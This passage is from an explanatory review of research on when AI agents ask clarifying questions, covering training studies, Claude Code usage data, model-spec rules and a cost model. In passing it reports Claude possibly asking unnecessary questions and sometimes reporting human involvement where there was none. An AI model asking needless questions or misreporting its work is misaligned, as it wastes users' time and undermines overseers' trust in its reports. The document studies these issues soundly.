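CIGAsk compares the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. After training on the example conversations, they had answer scores of 0.54 and 0.58, and the rest of the training raised these to 0.67 and 0.80. The fully trained smaller model scored higher than the larger model trained only on the examples, but the larger model gained more from the rest of the training. The larger model asked clarifying questions on 87% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 54% for the smaller one, but its rate on clear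 queries was only 8 percentage points higher.

Training mostly determines how readily these small models ask questions, and extra size seems to make the questions better. None of the models trained in these experiments was close in size to the strongest current models, which may need less training or respond to it differently.

### Stopping too soon

A model can learn to ask good questions without learning how many to ask. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to find out what image a user wants. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share of the removed details that appeared in its final description. One simulated user answered every question, while an impatient one stopped answering at an unpredictable point, on average after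 about two thirds of the questions.

When each model had to ask exactly as many questions as there were missing details, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details from the patient user and the trained one 78%. Without asking questions, they recovered 15% and 14%. So the trained model was no better at guessing, but its questions added about five times as many details.

With the impatient user, the model trained with patient users recovered 69% of the details, about 41 points more than the untrained model. The researchers also trained a version with impatient users, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it recovered slightly less, 66%.

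The trained models did worse when they could decide when to stop asking questions. They could ask up to two questions per missing detail, but the simulated users answered 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed, and the models recovered 7 to 13 points less. This is not surprising, because the number was fixed throughout training, so the models had never practised deciding when to stop. They still recovered 45 to 58 points more than the untrained model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

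### New subjects and real people

The skill only partly carries over to new kinds of request. Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models on everyday requests, then tested them on the search queries in AmbigQA. Qwen3.5 asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous queries and Gemma 3 on 34%, both up from 1%. Judging from the published scores, about two thirds of the queries they asked about were ambiguous. More than half of all AmbigQA queries are ambiguous, so the models chose only a little better than at random.

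In CIGAsk's transfer test, the trained model asked about 9.4% of the queries in NQ Open, a collection of real Google searches that it had not trained on. Li, Wu and Meng count this low rate as a success because the model did not start asking about everything. But according to Zhang, Knox and Choi, human annotators found about 56% of NQ Open queries ambiguous, so the model may instead have failed to detect ambiguity outside its training data. CLEAT did better in two environments kept out of training, raising success in one from 49% to 58%, but both belong to the same benchmark as two of the training environments.

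Simulated users could also teach a model habits that don't work on people. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced their simulated user with a much smaller model, its replies matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of eight cases they checked. The model they trained with it asked clarifying questions for 46% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% for the model trained with the original simulated user. Real users who misread questions or answer carelessly might weaken training in the same way.

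M R and colleagues tested their model on 76 people, so their study is the most informative of these about real use. Each participant looked at a photograph, described it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The assistant then wrote a fuller description and generated an image from it. Everyone used both the trained and the untrained model, and nothing in the task showed which was which.

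| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the questions brought the result to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the trained model, each question improved the description and the image more than three times as much. The absolute gains are small, and the study did not establish whether people would notice them.

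People answered fewer questions with the trained model, but they read and wrote more words. Both models kept asking questions until told to stop, so the number fell because participants stopped sooner. They may have felt that they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or the longer questions may have tired them. Rounds were about a minute and a half shorter, but some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model produced less than half as much text, most of it reasoning that participants never saw. Participants could also look at the photograph at any time, whereas someone planning a holiday may not yet know what they want.

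### A separate agent instead of retraining

A model that already has some ability to notice missing information may make better use of it, without retraining, when the work is split between two agents. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), one agent checks for missing information while the main agent edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

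*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) summarises further results from a revised version of the paper. Sonnet solved 54.8% of the tasks when it could not ask questions and 70.4% when it had complete instructions, and the pair closed nearly all of that gap. The pair asked about three questions per task on 69% of the tasks. On the other 31%, they did about as well as Sonnet did without asking (76.9% against 77.6%), which suggests that they were right not to ask. These figures imply that success on the tasks where they did ask rose from about 45% to 66%, or roughly seven points per question.

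With Kimi K2.6, an open model, the pair also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions per task. The arrangement that made Sonnet selective did not make Kimi selective, and the user had to answer many more questions for the same success rate.

The single agent also tended to ask late. With Sonnet, it asked 44% of its questions in the last stage of the work, when it had already committed to an approach. The pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. An agent may be less likely to check for missing information while it is writing code.

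With this approach, the model itself still needs good judgment. CONTRA is a method that compares the programs different answers would lead to. Its developers tested it and the approach from *Ask or Assume?* on the programming tasks from ClarifyCodeBench. They report that the *Ask or Assume?* approach often missed necessary questions, and that CONTRA did better with all four models they tried, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent repairing software can check the request against a whole codebase, which may make gaps easier to spot than in a short programming exercise.

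### More questions or fewer

Whether training raises or lowers the number of questions depends mainly on how often the model already asks. Most models that haven't been trained to ask questions almost never do so unless prompted, so training raises the number, and the increase can be large. In the study by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, a request that omits both the goal and the details lacks about five pieces of information. The trained model obtained 0.87 of these per turn, so it would need five or six turns to get them all. If each question took three minutes, that would be more than 15 minutes, and few people would spend that long to get a dinner recommendation.

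Trained models ask fewer questions than models that already ask a lot. In the study with real people, both models asked at every turn, but participants answered about 40% fewer questions from the trained one. The small model in *Asking What Matters* asked three questions per task, compared with GPT-5's five. Results were as good or better in both cases, so the drop in questions did not come from guessing more.

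The reward also matters, and most of these rewards include little penalty for taking up the user's time. M R and colleagues did not penalise questions at all. On the finance queries, CIGAsk penalised needless questions but not a second or third question about an ambiguous query. Such rewards encourage a model to ask about anything that might help, even if answering would take the user more time than it saves. Zhang, Bao and colleagues did penalise each turn, and they advise developers to adjust how often a model asks to suit the application. A model that drafts contracts could then learn to ask more questions than one that suggests restaurants, even if both started from the same weights.

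## Questions in real use, and what they cost per task

In most of the tests so far, researchers removed information from a request and a language model played the user. Records of real use show how often an agent asks when people write their own requests for their own work. Anthropic has published two large studies of such records from Claude Code, its programming agent. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the sessions, so they had Claude classify them and checked the results against other data where they could.

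### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares 500,000 interactive sessions by how complex the user's goal was. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often on harder tasks, but their rate rose more slowly. According to a blog post by Cosmic JS, a company that sells content-management software, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from a user's message to the point where Claude stops working.

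The rule for a single question predicts this pattern, because complex tasks leave more undecided and mistakes on them take longer to fix. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of how unsure it is. But it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. In Plan Mode, Claude drafts a plan for the user to approve before it changes any files. If people use Plan Mode mainly for complex tasks, Claude could ask more questions on those tasks even if it judged its own uncertainty poorly.

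Usage records can't easily show whether the questions were good, because they don't include the complete version of the request, which a benchmark has but withholds from the model. If Claude guesses wrong and the user doesn't notice, the session looks the same as a successful one.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common ones.

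| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were about vague requests. Choices between approaches probably count as clarifying questions too, since Claude needed to learn which one the user preferred, and including them raises the share to 48%. Adding requests for test results and credentials raises it to 81%. Requests for approval are a different kind of stop. A figure for how often Claude "asks for clarification" could therefore vary greatly depending on the definition.

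Better models would reduce some of these stops more than others. A model that understands its users better could settle more of the choices between approaches by itself, and an agent with wider access could run the tests and read the results. Even a much more capable model would still have to ask for a password it had never seen.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions must have come after Claude guessed when it could have asked, while others would have corrected plain mistakes. Another 5% came from people who changed their requirements partway through, which an earlier question might not have prevented.

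### Fewer interventions

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People seem to have got better results with less attention, as one would hope to see if leaving decisions to them were taking less of their effort.

However, interventions can fall while questions rise. A person can step in without a question from Claude, and a good question can make stepping in unnecessary. Suppose an older model asks nothing and the user corrects it five times, while a newer one asks three questions at the start and needs one correction. Interventions could also fall because a newer model guesses more and its users have stopped checking. The higher success rate makes that less likely, but Claude judged success as well, and it may not have recognised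 every wrong guess.

Users also gained experience over those months. Across all users of Claude Code, newcomers let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt more because they watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Experience could therefore raise or lower the number of interventions, depending on whether approvals are counted.

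The mix of work also changed. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. These figures cover customers rather than Anthropic's staff, and a partly different period. But if the staff's work shifted similarly, that alone could have changed how often they had to step in, because fixing a fault often takes several rounds of trying something and reporting what happened.

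Changes to the product are harder to separate from changes to the model. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers may have lowered the figure without any change in the model.

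The February study does not break down its ask rates by model release, so it can't show whether newer Claude models ask questions less often for the same work. A convincing comparison would have similar people do similar tasks with successive models in the same product, and would count questions separately from interventions.

### Who makes the decisions

The second study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

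People therefore made most of the decisions about what they wanted, probably more by stating them in their prompts than by answering questions. Claude may have made some of the other planning decisions because the user didn't care, and others by guessing at something the user would have wanted to decide. The classifier doesn't measure who should have made each decision, so the 70% is not a target.

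A typical session had about four turns. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per turn when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The amount of work per prompt also varied with the user's expertise in the task at hand, which Claude rated on a five-point scale. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in typical expert sessions. Experts also did somewhat different work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each step up the scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this comes to about 41%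 more actions and 63% more output, much less than the raw difference.

Part of the remaining difference follows from how the study measured expertise. It counted precise directions as one sign of an expert, so by definition experts tended to leave fewer gaps. An accountant who lists the rules a script must enforce gives Claude less to ask about than someone who asks for "a script for the accounts".

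Experts got more work per prompt without worse results. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices, meaning that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices might therefore gain most from a well-chosen question, but they are also the least likely to know the answer to a technical one.

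As a company's staff become more expert, each prompt could produce more work even if the model stays the same. Comparisons between models therefore need to hold users' expertise constant, as Anthropic's regression does for the amount of work per prompt.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models, as they become smarter and take more consequential actions, need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. This should lead to fewer questions if the models judge correctly.

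The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not stand by their request on reflection, or who might want to know about a new opportunity. He quotes a passage against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

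That kind of check could become more common as models improve. A weak model has to ask what the email should say. A stronger one can write it without help, but may also foresee that the user will regret sending it, and so have a concern to raise that the weaker model would have missed.

Other parts of the revision instead give the model less reason to ask questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An assistant that remembers its user always flies from San Francisco doesn't need to ask for the departure city. Mowshowitz reports that the rule about controlling side effects has also moved to a level that users can override, so a user can explicitly tell an agent to be less cautious about them. He adds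 that this may make little practical difference, because users already had much of that power.

Mowshowitz considers the new text similar in practice to the old. An earlier version, from October 2025, gives an example of how to reduce interruptions. A user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant replies with one message that lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead. The user can correct any of these in one reply. OpenAI wanted this kind of agreement to settle the most consequential uncertainties at the start and prevent needless exchanges later. It also warned that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit.

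These documents describe what developers want, and the models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover many kinds of behavior, from tone to safety, so the improvement since GPT-4o is weak evidence about clarifying questions.

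Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, which are the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, tells Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response and to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. It also tells Claude to check whether a file the user mentions is there, which can make it unnecessary to ask the user.

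The prompt has an exception for when a user says an over-the-counter medicine is for a child. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. The stated reason is that the right dose depends on the child's weight and the product, and that a small error can seriously harm an infant. The rule for a single question leads to the same policy, because a wrong guess about a dose is far worse than a short delay.

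In its report on Claude Code, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This can be consistent with the chat prompt, because a wrong guess is easier to correct in a chat than after an agent has spent 45 minutes building on it. But the two policies could lead the same model to ask questions at quite different rates in chat and in Claude Code.

Developers have for some time treated whether a model asks questions as a setting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of May 2024 described an "interactive" option, on by default, that made the model more talkative and had it ask clarifying questions. Turning it off gave plain output for other software, where there may be nobody to reply. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy instead of letting it rise with the agent's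 ability.

The LHAW test with the busy executive showed that even a short note in the prompt can considerably change how often a model asks questions. If a model asks half as many questions as its predecessor, a change to the developer's prompt is the first explanation to check.

### Adding up the cost

When a model leaves some decisions to the user and guesses at the rest, the user pays for the questions and for the guesses that turn out wrong. If every reply settles its question,

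cost per task = n × c + the sum of (1 − p)L over all the choices the model guesses

Here n is the number of questions and c is the time lost to one interruption. As before, p is the chance that a guess is right and L is the time a wrong guess wastes. Dividing the result by the hours the person would have needed to do the work alone gives the time lost per hour of delegated work.

In a hypothetical example, an agent asks four questions on a one-hour task and six on an eight-hour task, and each question takes the user three minutes. The user spends 12 minutes on questions in the shorter task and 18 in the longer one, but the time per hour of delegated work falls from 12 minutes to a little over two. It falls whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the task. In this example, the agent could ask up to 31 questions on the longer task and still take less of the user's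 time per hour than on the shorter one.

Suppose the agent also guesses at six other choices on the short task and 30 on the long one, and is right 95% of the time. A wrong guess is assumed to waste 30 minutes in the first two columns of the table and 120 minutes in the last two, since an early mistake on a long task might waste that much.

| | One-hour task | Eight-hour task | Eight-hour task, costlier mistakes | Costlier mistakes, asks about everything |
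|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Minutes spent on questions | 12 | 18 | 18 | 108 |
| Average minutes lost to wrong guesses | 9 | 45 | 180 | 0 |
| Total minutes per task | 21 | 63 | 198 | 108 |
| Total minutes per hour of work | 21 | 8 | 25 | 13.5 |

If each mistake wastes 30 minutes, the long task involves three times as much lost time as the short one, but only eight minutes per hour of work, compared with 21 for the short task. If each mistake wastes 120 minutes, the long task's lost time rises to 25 minutes per hour, even though the agent asks no more questions than before. When a mistake wastes more than 100 minutes, the long task involves more lost time than the short one per hour as well as per task.

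The agent in the third column also follows the wrong policy. A guess loses six minutes on average and a question takes three, so the agent should ask about all 30 choices it guesses at. In the fourth column it does, and the total falls from 198 minutes to 108, although it asks six times as many questions and would look worse if judged only by that number.

Few people would put up with 36 interruptions in a day's work. The agent could instead put most of the choices in one plan, as in the London example. If the user could check all 36 in two 15-minute sittings, the total would fall to half an hour, or less than four minutes per hour of work. But people may skim a long plan and approve something they would have objected to in a separate question, and some choices only come up after the work begins.

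Questions on long tasks may also take more than three minutes each, because the user has turned to something else by the time a question arrives. If each of the six questions took ten minutes, the questions and the 30-minute mistakes on the eight-hour task would together take 105 minutes, or about 13 minutes per hour, which is still less than on the short task.

### Which terms have numbers

In real use, the best-measured quantity is how often Claude Code asks. Combining the two Anthropic studies gives a rough estimate of n. If Claude asks in 16.4% of turns and a session has four turns, it stops to ask about 0.7 times per session. Complex sessions probably have more turns than average, and with ten turns it would ask about 1.6 times. If each answer takes three minutes, the user would spend about two to five minutes answering per session. On the simplest tasks, where Claude asks less than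 half as often, answering would take less than a minute in a four-turn session.

Agents in the benchmarks often asked three to five questions per task. The lower figure for real use is not surprising, because the benchmark tasks have information deliberately removed, and some include instructions to ask questions. A single stop in Claude Code can also contain several questions.

The February study offers some evidence that Claude asks fewer questions per hour of work as tasks become more complex. It asked a little more than twice as often per turn on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the amount of work probably grew far more than that. In a separate sample of individual actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing one line of code, and 67% of the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic regards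 both figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Most estimates of c still come from older studies of office work. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so many questions probably reach users while they are still thinking about the request, when an interruption is less disruptive. Questions that arrive after 45 minutes of work are rarer, but each is likely to be more disruptive.

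The largest gap in the evidence is the loss from wrong guesses. Benchmarks measure how often models guess wrong on requests that researchers have deliberately made unclear, which is a poor estimate of p for ordinary requests. For L, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible (for example, emailing a customer). That limits the worst losses, but an agent can still waste hours on changes that are easy to undo.

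The formula also leaves out the time people spend watching the agent. A user who approves nothing in advance and steps in when something looks wrong has to keep watching between interventions. An agent that stops asking questions may therefore leave the user with less answering but more supervising, and a count of questions or interventions would then overstate how much effort the user saved.

Even so, the rough figures suggest that mistakes may take more of the user's time than questions do. If Claude asked twice as often in a four-turn session on a complex task, the user would spend about two extra minutes on questions. The extra questions would make up for that time if they prevented one 30-minute mistake in every 15 such sessions.
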